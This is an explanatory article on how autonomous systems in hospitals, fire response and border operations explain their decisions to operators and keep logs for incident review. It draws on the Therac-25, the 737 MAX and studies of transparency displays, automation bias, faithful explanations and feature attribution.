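# Explaining autonomous systems' decisions to their operators, and using decision logs after incidents, in hospitals, fire response and border operations

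## What does it mean for an autonomous system to explain itself to its operator?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects actions or recommendations based on its own assessment of a situation, without a person choosing each step. In hospitals, fire response and border operations, such systems usually have an operator, a person who supervises them during use and can accept, correct or stop what they do. An explanation gives the operator the reasons for the system's action or recommendation. A decision log records those actions and recommendations for people who later review an accident, a near miss or a disputed decision.

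The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, had neither in usable form. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays, and eleven went into use in the United States and Canada. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the history from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

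The machine had little autonomy by present standards. The operator typed in a prescribed dose, and the software set up the beam and monitored it through sensors. But when the software detected a fault during treatment, it chose by itself between a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset, and a "treatment pause", which let the operator resume by pressing a single key, "P". Operators took a pause as a sign that the fault was minor.

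On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for electron treatment on his back. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, and went back and changed it to "e" for electron. The screen showed "verified" and then "beam ready". She started the beam, and after a moment the machine shut down with a treatment pause and the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine gave the meaning as "dose input 2", and Leveson and Turner report that the hospital had no other document explaining it. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested. Pauses were routine and had never hurt anyone, so she pressed "P" to continue, and the same thing happened. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against the 180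 prescribed. He died five months later. Within three weeks of the first accident, the same operator made the same correction while preparing another man for treatment. The machine injured him and displayed the same message, and he died on 1 May.

An operator in her position needs to know what happened, why it happened, and what to do next. The display showed a small dose, which was false, because the radiation had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. Nothing on the screen explained the cause. She had made her correction while the machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the routine that set the beam's operating parameters never detected the change. The pause suggested that she could safely continue, but continuing caused a second overdose.

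Cryptic wording was therefore the smaller defect. A message in plain English stating that the patient had received too little radiation would have been easier to read but just as dangerous. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents and warn against attributing them to a single cause. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its independent protective circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. The final repair plan for the Therac-25 replaced the codes with meaningful messages. It also added a hardware shutdown and made every dose-measurement fault trigger a full suspension, neither of which depended on anyone reading a message correctly.

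Pilots ask much the same questions of cockpit automation. Barshi, Degani and colleagues recall in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that when airlines first introduced automated flight control, the researcher Earl Wiener observed that pilots wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got there and what it would do next. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 show why the reason matters. Several automatic functions could push the aircraft's nose down. Pulling back on the control column stopped the movement if the autopilot was responsible, but not if a function called MCAS was. A pilot who could not tell which function was active could not predict whether this obvious remedy would work.

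### Explanation, transparency and the decision log

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, find no universally applicable definition of an explainable system, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that writers use "explainability" and "transparency" in overlapping senses. The two terms are still worth distinguishing because they refer to different things that a buyer or regulator might ask for.

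An explanation is information given to a person about why the system acted or advised as it did. By this definition, neither the error message "Malfunction 54" nor a risk score alone is an explanation. The IEEE 7001 standard, as quoted in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), defines transparency very broadly as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, which could include a printed manual. For supervision, it is more useful to define transparency narrowly, as the extent to which a display lets the operator see the system's goals, reasoning and expected results during operation. Such a display supports situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next.

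A decision log is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, internal state, choices and actions, and of what its operator saw and did. A hospital can have a transparent display but no log, if the screen clears after each patient, or a complete log that no nurse could read during a shift.

### Before, during and after the action

In *Explainability*, their guidance on self-driving cars, Omeiza and Kunze ask that an autonomous system be able to explain what it has perceived, what it plans to do and what it has done. How an operator can use an explanation depends on when it comes. Before an action, the operator can refuse it, and during the action, the operator can correct or stop it. Afterwards, the operator can only repair any damage, learn from what happened and decide whether to let the system do the same thing again.

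At Tyler, the information before the action ("beam ready") was wrong. Information during the action would have been useless because the machine delivered the overdose in less than a second. When a system acts faster than a person can read, either the explanation has to come beforehand or a protective device has to act without the person. The message after the first shutdown still mattered a great deal because the operator was about to choose whether to resume. In repetitive work, the explanation of one action also informs the operator's decision about the next.

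Different people need different explanations of the same event. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that users, regulators and accident investigators, lawyers and society at large each require transparency of their own kind. The Therac-25 bears this out:

- A developer needs technical detail. The number in "Malfunction 54" identified a signal channel in the machine's electronics, which might help an engineer find the faulty circuit.
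- An operator needs to know, within seconds, whether the reading is reliable and whether to continue.
- The second Tyler patient asked, "What happened to me?" A patient, or a traveller whom an automated check has singled out, rarely supervises the system and needs an account clear enough to seek treatment or lodge a complaint.
- An investigator has more time than any of them and needs the most complete record.

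AECL's investigators had no such record. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. Leveson and Turner point out that without a saved record of the machine's internal state nobody can establish whether a sensor misread, the software issued a wrong command or a moving part failed. At Marietta, Georgia, the site of the first accident, the printout feature was off and no paper copy of the treatment data existed. The Tyler fault came to light because the operator remembered her keystrokes and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised them until he could type fast enough to reproduce it. Few investigations can count on a witness like that. (What a log must contain to take her place is a question of its own.)

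### Noticing, intervening and answering

Oversight means noticing that something is wrong, intervening in time, and answering for the result. People tend to treat these three duties as one, and then expect one explanation to serve them all.

During the first Tyler accident, the operator did not notice the overdose because her display indicated an underdose, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio link was broken. During the second, the intercom worked, and she heard the machine's noise and her patient moaning. She noticed at once that something was wrong, without help from the explanation on the screen, but it was too late to prevent the injury. Frequent messages had also made her less attentive. She testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

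An operator can intervene successfully for a while without understanding what the system is doing. On Lion Air flight 610, the 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018, the crew did not know that MCAS existed. Barshi and colleagues report that the captain still corrected its effect after each of 21 activations and kept the aircraft flying. He did not say what he was doing, and when he handed over to the first officer, the first officer corrected too little and the aircraft dived into the sea. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 supposedly did know about MCAS and had refreshed their knowledge of the procedure for disabling it, but they crashed too. Knowing why a system is acting is evidently not enough when the operator has too little time, or too many alarms, to act on that knowledge.

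Operators may have to answer for a result long after the decision was made. Omeiza and Kunze describe accountability as being called to account before some authority, which must be able to judge whether a decision met the relevant standards and to hold someone responsible if it did not. An explanation that arrives weeks later can serve this purpose well, even though it prevented nothing. A live display that helps an operator catch an error may still leave her with no evidence when a court or a family asks about it. Hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, had to account for a patient's burns after AECL wrote to them that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the injury. They put it down to "cause unknown". A year later, after a second overdose at the same hospital, they concluded that the machine had caused the first one too.

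### Accepting and rejecting advice

Many autonomous systems in hospitals and at borders only make recommendations, and a person decides. To oversee such a system, that person must be able to follow its advice when it is right (correct acceptance) and refuse it when it is wrong (correct rejection). Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. It makes people worse at correct rejection, and this can happen even while overall results improve.

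Suppose an adviser is right in 75 of 100 cases, and each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always yields the right decision. Before explanations are introduced, an operator accepts 60 of the 75 right recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, making 75 correct decisions. With explanations, the same operator accepts 70 of the right recommendations and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions.

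| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 60 (80%) | 70 (93%) | 75 (100%) |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 15 (60%) | 10 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 80 | 75 |

Accuracy rose by five points while correct rejection fell by twenty. The operator has become more willing to accept recommendations, and because right ones outnumber wrong ones by three to one, accepting more of them raises accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a weak measure here. As the last column shows, a person who checks nothing scores as well as the operator did without explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise warns that good performance with an accurate system may only reflect compliance. For that reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow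 advice from how well they tell one case from another.

The arithmetic also shows when the improvement would vanish. If *p* is the share of cases on which the adviser is right, *a* the rate of correct acceptance and *r* the rate of correct rejection, then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

At the rates in the table, explanations raise the operator's accuracy only if the adviser is right in more than 60% of cases. If that falls to 50%, say because a hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient, the operator is right 67% of the time with explanations and 70% without them. Explanations also cut the number of right recommendations refused from 15 to 5, but raised the number of wrong ones accepted from 10 to 15. If following a wrong recommendation does more than twice the harm of refusing a right one, the operator with explanations does more harm in total, despite being more accurate.

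Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, observed this pattern with an AI adviser that was right in exactly 75% of cases. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, with written reasons for each verdict. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%). It accepted correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

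The drop in correct rejection should be interpreted cautiously, because the differences across the four versions of the display were small enough to be due to chance. Separate verdicts did measurably lower correct rejection, from 41.9% to 35.8%, but written reasons had no detectable effect (40.0% without them, 37.7% with them). Every group also did worse than the AI would have done alone. The participants were members of the public looking at car listings, without the training or stakes of a radiographer or border officer.

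These counts do not by themselves prove automation bias. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, a case is not evidence of reliance if the person had already reached the same answer as the AI. The operator in the worked example accepted 15 wrong recommendations, but she might have got some of those cases wrong without the system. To estimate how many errors the advice caused, a researcher has to record her judgement before she sees the advice, or have a comparable group decide the same cases without the system.

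## What do operators need to know, and when?

An operator needs enough situation awareness to recognise wrong advice and reject it, or to recognise a wrong action and stop it. Human-factors researchers commonly divide situation awareness into the three levels Mica Endsley set out in 1995: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, apply this definition to people supervising crewless ships from the shore. Such an operator might see another vessel on the screen, understand that her own ship has to give way, and anticipate that the two will pass too close unless hers turns soon.

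Each level depends on the one before. At Tyler, the Therac-25's false dose reading left the operator unable to foresee the second overdose.

### What the display should show

An operator has to be aware of the autonomous system as well as its surroundings. In 2014 Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which lists what a system needs to show to support this awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) illustrates the model with a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers and chooses its own actions on the way to a meeting point.

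| SAT level | What the display shows | Example from the mule | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and plans | Its location, its goal and its remaining resources | Notice what the system is doing |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | The main factor behind its current action, such as time | Judge whether the reason is a good one |
| 3 | Predicted results and uncertainty | Expected arrival time and use of resources | Prepare for a problem before it occurs |

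Level 1 is enough for the operator to notice that a machine is heading somewhere unexpected. Level 2 lets her correct a plan that rests on a bad assumption. Suppose a planning system chooses a convoy's route to satisfy three constraints, and an intelligence report shows the operator that one of them no longer matters. She can tell the system to ignore that constraint if the display lists it, but if she sees only the route, she may never realise that a better one exists. Level 3 gives her time to act, and she can use its uncertainty estimates to decide which predictions to check.

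Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the SAT levels are independent, so a screen can show a drone's predicted path without giving a reason for it. A designer can therefore decide which information is worth the operator's attention at a given moment.

Experiments have produced different results on how much attention the extra information requires. In the mule experiment, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, using four versions of its display in turn. They understood the robot's reasons better, and predicted its future state better, with all three levels than with the first two alone. Their workload did not differ between displays. Adding marks for uncertainty did not help further. The display used icons that the designers had tested with users, so the result may not hold for paragraphs of text. The same review describes an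 experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. Neither experiment shows whether operators who can see a system's reasoning catch more of its mistakes.

### What operators ask about

The SAT model is based on a theory of awareness. Researchers have also consulted people who work with autonomous systems, but the studies described here cover nuclear plants and underwater vehicles, which differ in many ways from hospitals, fire response and border operations.

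Hazel Taylor and colleagues interviewed 16 people with a stake in the nuclear industry. They presented scenarios, asked what information each person would want, and compared the answers with how people explain behaviour to one another. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) treats those interviews as a first step towards finding out what nuclear workers need, and proposes a system designed to answer two kinds of question.

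Some explanations concern something the system has already done. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a wheeled robot that patrols a store of radioactive waste, measuring radiation at set points. The operator asks why it abandoned its route to point B and went to point C instead. The answer is that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and its rules forbid collisions. This is a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason for one action instead of a stated alternative. The robot could also supply a picture so that the operator can check whether the obstacle is really there.

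The other kind concerns something the system will not do. An inspector asks why the robot cannot go to a point close to a waste drum. The software tests the instruction without moving the robot, finds that it breaks a rule, and reports that the point is closer to the drum than the robot is allowed to go. Answers like this are most useful before the robot starts work, because the inspector can test the robot's limits without putting anything at risk.

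*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes software that answers "why" and "why not" questions about underwater vehicles in a chat window. An expert watched recorded missions and "spoke aloud" the reasons for the vehicles' behaviour, and the researchers arranged these reasons in a decision tree for the software to use. For instance, a vehicle spiralling upwards might be going up to get a GPS position or moving to a safe depth.

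They then tested three styles of answer on 21 people who worked with software for underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers. One group of seven saw several possible reasons in detail, another saw only the most likely reason in detail, and the third saw several reasons in a few words each. The third group rated its general understanding of the vehicles highest, at 5.86 out of 7, compared with 5.31 for the group given several detailed reasons and 5.00 for the group given one. People were rating their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they were right. The study also compared ready-made styles and did not ask operators what else they wanted to know. It still seems sensible to offer more than one reason when data are incomplete, because in one of the missions the most likely reason changed as more information arrived, and people who had seen only one reason had no warning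 of the alternative.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, regulations, reports and research papers into six categories and 21 subcategories. Five specialists reviewed the scheme, and 412 of another 448 requirements fitted it. Two of the categories bear directly on explanation. One covers information that keeps the operator aware, such as the system's status. The other covers information that should influence a decision, such as a recommendation with its reasons, or a notice that the system has too little data to recommend anything. A designer who gives both kinds the same prominence will either interrupt the operator constantly or make the messages that need an answer easy to miss. The requirements reflect what standards bodies and researchers thought worth requiring, so operators might never use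 some of the information.

### How the situation changes the answer

People mostly want an explanation when something surprises them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described a kitchen robot's behaviour to 33 students and academics. In one example, the user asks the robot to put cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to open the dishwasher before collecting any. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3. Participants preferred explanations that gave only the few facts that mattered, such as that the robot could not open the door with its hands full. They rated these 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.88 for a long account of the robot's beliefs and 1.59 for a statement of its overall goal.

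Wang and colleagues suggest that a robot should keep a list of the actions a user expects to follow one another, and explain itself when it departs from the list. This would spare users many useless messages. In safety-critical work, however, a system should also report dangerous conditions when its behaviour looks ordinary. At Tyler, the treatment pause was familiar, and the operator responded as she always had.

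Operators can read less when they have less time or more machines to watch. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recordings of simulated search missions to 78 people without drone experience and seven with it. Participants imagined being emergency responders watching four drones on a map. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds, and in some, two drones changed behaviour at the same time, for example because one reported mist and the other a person.

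A short explanation showed the event and the drone's response next to the drone's icon on the map. A detailed one added a box with changes to the flight and pictures from the camera. When two events happened at the same time, 64% of the inexperienced participants who saw short explanations noticed both and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed ones. The 78 people were spread over five recordings, so the gap is only a few people. But the participants' comments support it. The most common complaint, including among experienced participants, was that things happened too fast.

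Participants also had less time for checking when they had more machines to watch. When a single drone reported something, more than 80% of the inexperienced participants looked at its camera footage or wanted to. When two drones did, only about 20% looked at the footage from both. A design that relies on the operator verifying every explanation may work with one drone but might not with four.

What operators need to know also depends on how they can intervene. Zhang and colleagues distinguish shore operators who steer a ship in real time from those who monitor it and intervene only when necessary. Some operators who monitor assess incoming information and decide for themselves whether to take over, while others stand by until the system asks for help. An operator who is steering needs a continuous picture of the ship and its surroundings, and one who may have to take over needs predictions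 early enough to act on them. An operator on standby has not been following events, so a request for help needs to include enough recent history to explain the current situation.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested one such request. A drone's command to return to its launch point failed, and the display showed a blinking controller icon with a message that a human had to take control to prevent a crash. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. The message was an instruction with a reason only a few words long. Luckcuck and colleagues likewise accept that an emergency may call for less detail, because explaining takes time that could be used to prevent harm.

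Operators have less use for an immediate explanation of an action they can do nothing about. If a hospital robot has already taken a longer corridor and will arrive a minute late, it need not show the reason until someone asks. If the delay affects a patient, it should show the reason at once so that staff can send a person instead.

### Limits and untested conditions

Operators also need to know what the system cannot do. Some limits are permanent, and training or a briefing can cover them. A program that reads chest scans may not have been tested on children, and a document scanner may not recognise a country's newest passport. Other limits depend on conditions that change during use, such as smoke, rain or a failing sensor, and operators need a warning when one applies.

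Confidence scores do not replace such warnings. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tried to reduce the load on operators by showing a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. In one recording, two drones reported events with high confidence, but one of these events had not happened, so the design gave the least detail about a decision that needed checking. A confidence score is the software's own estimate, and it can be high even when the camera records something unlike anything in the software's training data. In an earlier exercise with students, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it.

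A better warning compares present conditions with those in the system's tests. For the chest-scan program, this could be as simple as checking the patient's age. But the comparison works only for conditions that the system measures. A drone without an air thermometer cannot warn its pilot that the air is hotter than in any of its tests. The pilot needs to learn about this limit in the briefing before the flight.

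### An invented example: a drone turns back

Suppose a block of flats is on fire. One pilot supervises three drones that look for people at the windows, and she reports to an incident commander who is directing the crews. At 14:07, Drone 2 is moving along the third floor on the north side when it stops and heads back to its launch point. The event, people and figures in this example are invented.

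The pilot has about two seconds. At a normal reading speed of roughly four words a second, she can take in about eight words. The display puts seven next to the drone's icon:

> Drone 2 returning. Motor hot. Override available.

The message gives the drone's action, the reason for it and the pilot's option to intervene. A line on the map shows the drone's predicted path, so she does not have to read about it. The message omits the temperature, the limit and the battery level because they would only slow her down. It also does not mention that the high temperature reading may come from a faulty sensor, because she would probably let the drone return either way.

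A warning before the motor reached its limit would have served the pilot better. LeMasurier et al. (2024) contrast robots that respond to a failure after it occurs with robots that identify one in advance, during a task. If the software had reported half a minute earlier that the motor was heating up, the pilot could have chosen which windows to check first.

The commander does not fly the drones and has perhaps a minute. He needs to know what has happened to the search:

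> Drone 2 has left the north side because one motor was reading too hot. On the third floor it checked windows 1 to 4 and detected nobody, but smoke hid window 3. It did not reach windows 5 and 6. Drone 3 can get there in two minutes if it leaves the roof. Drone 2 may have a fault, or the fire may have heated its motor, in which case Drone 3 might also have to turn back.

The pilot can read this message over the radio in about half a minute. It includes the gap in the search because a commander who hears only that the drone has returned might assume it finished. "Detected nobody" is a weaker claim than "nobody is there", and the commander can tell from the remark about smoke where the difference matters most. The uncertainty about the cause belongs in the message because it affects a decision. If the fire is overheating the drones, sending Drone 3 could leave both the roof and the north side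 unwatched, so the commander may prefer to send a crew with a ladder.

At the debrief next day, nobody is in a hurry, and the crew and the drone's engineers want to know whether the drone was right to turn back. According to the University of York's *interpretability requirements*, incident investigators need the reasons for an individual decision, whereas developers generally need to understand the model as a whole. The account for the debrief therefore stays with this one flight:

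> At 14:07:31 the sensor on the rear left motor read 92 °C, above the limit of 90 °C. The other three motors read between 68 and 71 °C. When any motor exceeds the limit, the software orders a return to the launch point. It has no option to move away from the building and hover. The battery was at 58% and the radio link was normal, so neither caused the return. The pilot's screen showed the message at 14:07:32, and she did not take control. Drone 3 checked windows 5 and 6 at 14:11. The manufacturer has tested this model in air of up to 50 °C. The drone has no air thermometer, so the temperature near the wall is unknown.

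This version rules out a low battery and a lost signal, which usually trigger an automatic return in the drones that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied. It also shows why the drone did not back away and wait, an option the fire service can ask the manufacturer to add. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) ask for something similar in nuclear plants, where automation has to be predictable for operators and traceable for licence holders and regulators when it fails.

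The most useful details now are the motor temperatures, which would have been a distraction the day before. One motor was about 20 degrees hotter than the other three, which makes a faulty motor or sensor more likely than heat from the fire. An engineer can test both on a bench. If either is faulty, the service needs to repair one drone, but if both work, the pilots may have to keep every drone farther from the wall.

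## How can a system give a true account of why it acted?

In the invented debrief, the fire service was told that its drone turned back because a motor sensor read 92 °C and the limit was 90 °C. The service's engineers can check this account by replaying the flight in the drone's software with the reading lowered to 85 °C and everything else unchanged. If the account is right, the drone should continue along the third floor. If it still turns back, the account was wrong, even if it sounded reasonable.

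A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision, while a plausible one is believable but may name the wrong factors. A faithful explanation can include information that is false. If a drone turns back because a broken sensor reports that its cool motor is hot, the high reading is still the true reason for its return. Engineers need to know that reason because it leads them to the broken sensor.

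### A test for faithfulness

The replay is one case of a general test, in which people change the cause given in the explanation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. It also helps to change something not mentioned in the explanation, such as the wind, and see whether the decision stays the same. Without a replay, people can sometimes make the change in the real world, for instance by moving an object out of a robot's way.

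The test can mislead. If the drone's battery had also run low enough to trigger a return, lowering the temperature reading would not keep the drone at the building, even though the heat alone was enough to send it back. To discover this, the engineers would have to change the two readings separately and then together. Altering an input may also create a case that never occurs, such as a patient record with normal blood pressure and no pulse, and a model's response to it reveals little about ordinary cases. Engineers need to repeat the test on many cases before the system goes into use, because one successful replay covers only one decision and a pilot with two seconds to read a message has no time to run tests.

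### Rules and plans

The most direct way to get a faithful explanation is to build a system whose decisions come from rules, goals or plans that people can read. In the waste-store robot that Luckcuck and colleagues imagine, a belief-desire-intention agent makes the main decisions. The agent turns sensor data into logical statements (its beliefs), holds long-term goals (its desires) and commits to the goals it is pursuing now (its intentions). Programmers write its plans in advance, and certain events trigger each plan. The robot gives up its route to point B because sensor data produced the belief that an obstacle is ahead, and that belief triggered a different plan. A component called the explainer stores the data, the belief and the plan, and assembles them into an answer for the operator.

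That answer is faithful only if the stored items actually control the robot's actions. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore route all information through one "central executive", which contains both the agent and the explainer. Other components may exchange data directly only if the executive receives a copy. The design confines neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising objects in camera images. It also lets engineers check the agent's code exhaustively with a program before the robot starts work, for example to prove that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination.

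The operator sees only the short answer about the obstacle, which can mislead her because it stops at the agent's belief that the obstacle exists. If the vision network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the answer still gives the agent's true reason for its decision but does not reveal the mistake. "Why can't you" questions are also difficult in practice, because ordinary agents would have to be modified before they could test an instruction without acting on it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system when they described it, so the case for the design rests on its logic, without any trial with operators.

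### Comparing manoeuvres at sea

Many planners score a large number of options and choose the one with the best score. An operator watching one is likely to ask why it did not do what she would have done. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) generate answers to this question for a ship's collision-avoidance system that a navigator supervises.

The planner simulates a set of manoeuvres, each a fixed change to the autopilot's course and speed, and predicts where the other vessels will go. For each manoeuvre *m* it adds up seven costs, which cover collision risk, compliance with the international collision regulations, and changes of course and speed:

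total cost *C*(*m*) = *c*₁(*m*) + *c*₂(*m*) + … + *c*₇(*m*).

The software proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the proposal, it compares it with another manoeuvre from the same set, either the original route or the one with the lowest total among manoeuvres of a given type, such as turns to port. It then finds the criterion on which the proposal beats this alternative by the widest margin. A raw score is no use to a navigator, so the software replaces it with a familiar measure, such as the distance at which the ships will pass, and puts that into a ready-made sentence. The chart shows both tracks with the sentence beside them. The software also simulates the next stretch of the voyage, so that the navigator can see all this before the ship has to turn.

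Some invented numbers, with the seven costs merged into three, show what such a sentence conveys and what it omits.

| Cost | Turn to starboard (proposed) | Slow down | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Breach of the regulations | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Departure from planned course and speed | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 30 | 46 |

When asked why the ship should not slow down, the software gives collision risk, where the gap is 15. This passes the test, because without that cost the totals would be 12 for turning to starboard, 5 for slowing down and 28 for turning to port, and the ship would slow down. When asked why the ship should not turn to port, the software gives the regulations, where the gap is 20. This fails the test, because without that cost the totals would be 22, 30 and 26, and the ship would still turn to starboard. The software gives the largest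 difference between two manoeuvres, which may not be the one that decided the choice. It also doesn't mention that turning to starboard takes the ship further from its plan than slowing down would, so the navigator has to work that out from the courses and speeds on the display.

Jose and colleagues showed recordings of four simulated encounters to four experienced deck officers, who accepted or declined the planner's proposal in each. The officers accepted the proposal in 12 of the 16 decisions. Three of the four declined the same one, in which two vessels approached head-on, because they wanted to contact the other ships and then take a route that breaks one of the regulations. The explanations could compare only manoeuvres that the planner had simulated, which did not include a radio call.

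The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the planner's reasoning, but they were less sure that they had enough information to decide. Their ratings also suggested extra workload. One officer hardly looked at the explanation in the first encounter because the track on the chart made the reason obvious, while another expected explanations to help most when several ships were nearby. Three of the four would have liked to choose the alternative themselves. No officer worked without explanations for comparison, and the researchers did not score the decisions, so it is unclear whether the explanations improved them. Jose and colleagues warn that the novelty of the display may have raised the ratings. In their simulation, the planner also had the exact positions of the other vessels, which a ship relying on radar does not have.

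### Decision trees fitted to behaviour

Some planners contain no readable plan and no penalty scores that a person would recognise. Engineers can still describe such a planner by recording its actions in thousands of situations and fitting a small decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that predicts the same actions. To explain one action, the software follows the questions down the tree and puts the answers into words, such as "returning because the battery is below 30% and the wind is above 12 metres per second".

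That sentence describes the tree. It describes the planner only as far as the tree is a good copy, and the usual measure of this, the share of cases in which the two agree, overstates how well the tree copies rare actions. Suppose a drone's planner made 1,000 recorded decisions and turned the drone back in 40 of them. The tree predicts 25 of those returns, misses 15, and predicts five that did not happen. It agrees with the planner in 98% of cases, but a tree that always answered "continue" would agree in 96%. Pilots ask about returns, and the tree gets 15 of the 40 wrong. For those 15, the software should report that it has no explanation.

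Even perfect agreement between the tree and the planner would not prove that they base their decisions on the same thing. Late in a flight, the battery is low and the motors are hot, so a tree that checks the battery can match a planner that reacts to heat on every ordinary flight. The engineers can find out which one the planner reacts to by testing it with a full battery and a hot motor.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues built their tree for underwater vehicles from an expert's spoken account of the vehicles' behaviour, without fitting it to data. Such a tree is easier to put into natural language, but it is only as faithful as the expert's understanding of the software.

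### Feature attribution

Hospital software often produces a score, and staff want to know which measurements raised it. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. The best-known version uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

Let *v*(*S*) be the model's score when it has the patient's own values for the inputs in the set *S*, averaged over typical values for the rest. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

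φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S* and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. Put simply, one adds the inputs in every possible order, notes how much the score rises when *i* joins, and takes the average.

Suppose a program estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate, using heart rate and blood oxygen. The average patient scores 10%. For one patient, heart rate alone would give 20%, blood oxygen alone 30%, and the two together 60%. The two inputs can be added in only two orders.

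| Order | Points added by heart rate | Points added by oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate first | 10 (from 10 to 20) | 40 (from 20 to 60) |
| Oxygen first | 30 (from 30 to 60) | 20 (from 10 to 30) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The nurse sees a bar of 20 points for heart rate and a bar of 30 for oxygen, which together account for the whole rise from 10% to 60%. She may reasonably infer that a typical heart rate would lower the score by 20 points, to 40%. It would actually lower it to 30%, because the program treats the combination as more dangerous than the two signs separately. If the alarm sounds at 35% or above, it would stop when she expected it to continue. The Shapley values are correct, but each is an average over the different orders in which the measurements can be added, and she has used one to predict the effect of changing a single measurement.

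A worse error can arise when inputs are correlated. Another program might receive a patient's oxygen level and breathing rate but use only the oxygen level. Patients with low oxygen nearly always breathe fast. Some versions of the method fill in a missing input with values from similar patients, so a fast breathing rate alone implies low oxygen and raises the expected score to 60%. Each input then receives 25 of the 50 points, although the program ignores one of them. The test reveals this error, because changing the breathing rate in the record does not change the score. Versions that fill in values from randomly chosen patients avoid the error, but they make the program score combinations that real patients never have.

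Whichever version a hospital buys, the bars describe only the program, so a long bar for heart rate is not evidence that slowing the heart would help the patient.

### Concepts inside a self-driving car

Attribution needs inputs that the operator can understand, but a neural network turns the scene into a long list of numbers that means nothing to her. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the self-driving company Motional added a step with readable names to such a network and tried it in a real car (*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, 2026). This section has no comparable study from hospitals, fire services or border agencies.

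The original planner had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It considered 146 possible paths, converted each path and the surrounding scene into a list of numbers, and scored how closely the path resembled human driving. The car then followed the path with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues replaced the last layer, which did the scoring, with two new ones. The first is a classifier that estimates how strongly each of eight or ten concepts applies, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second scores the path using only the classifier's output. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled driving scenes and trained the new scoring layer to choose the same paths as the old planner, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the modified planner's driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1%.

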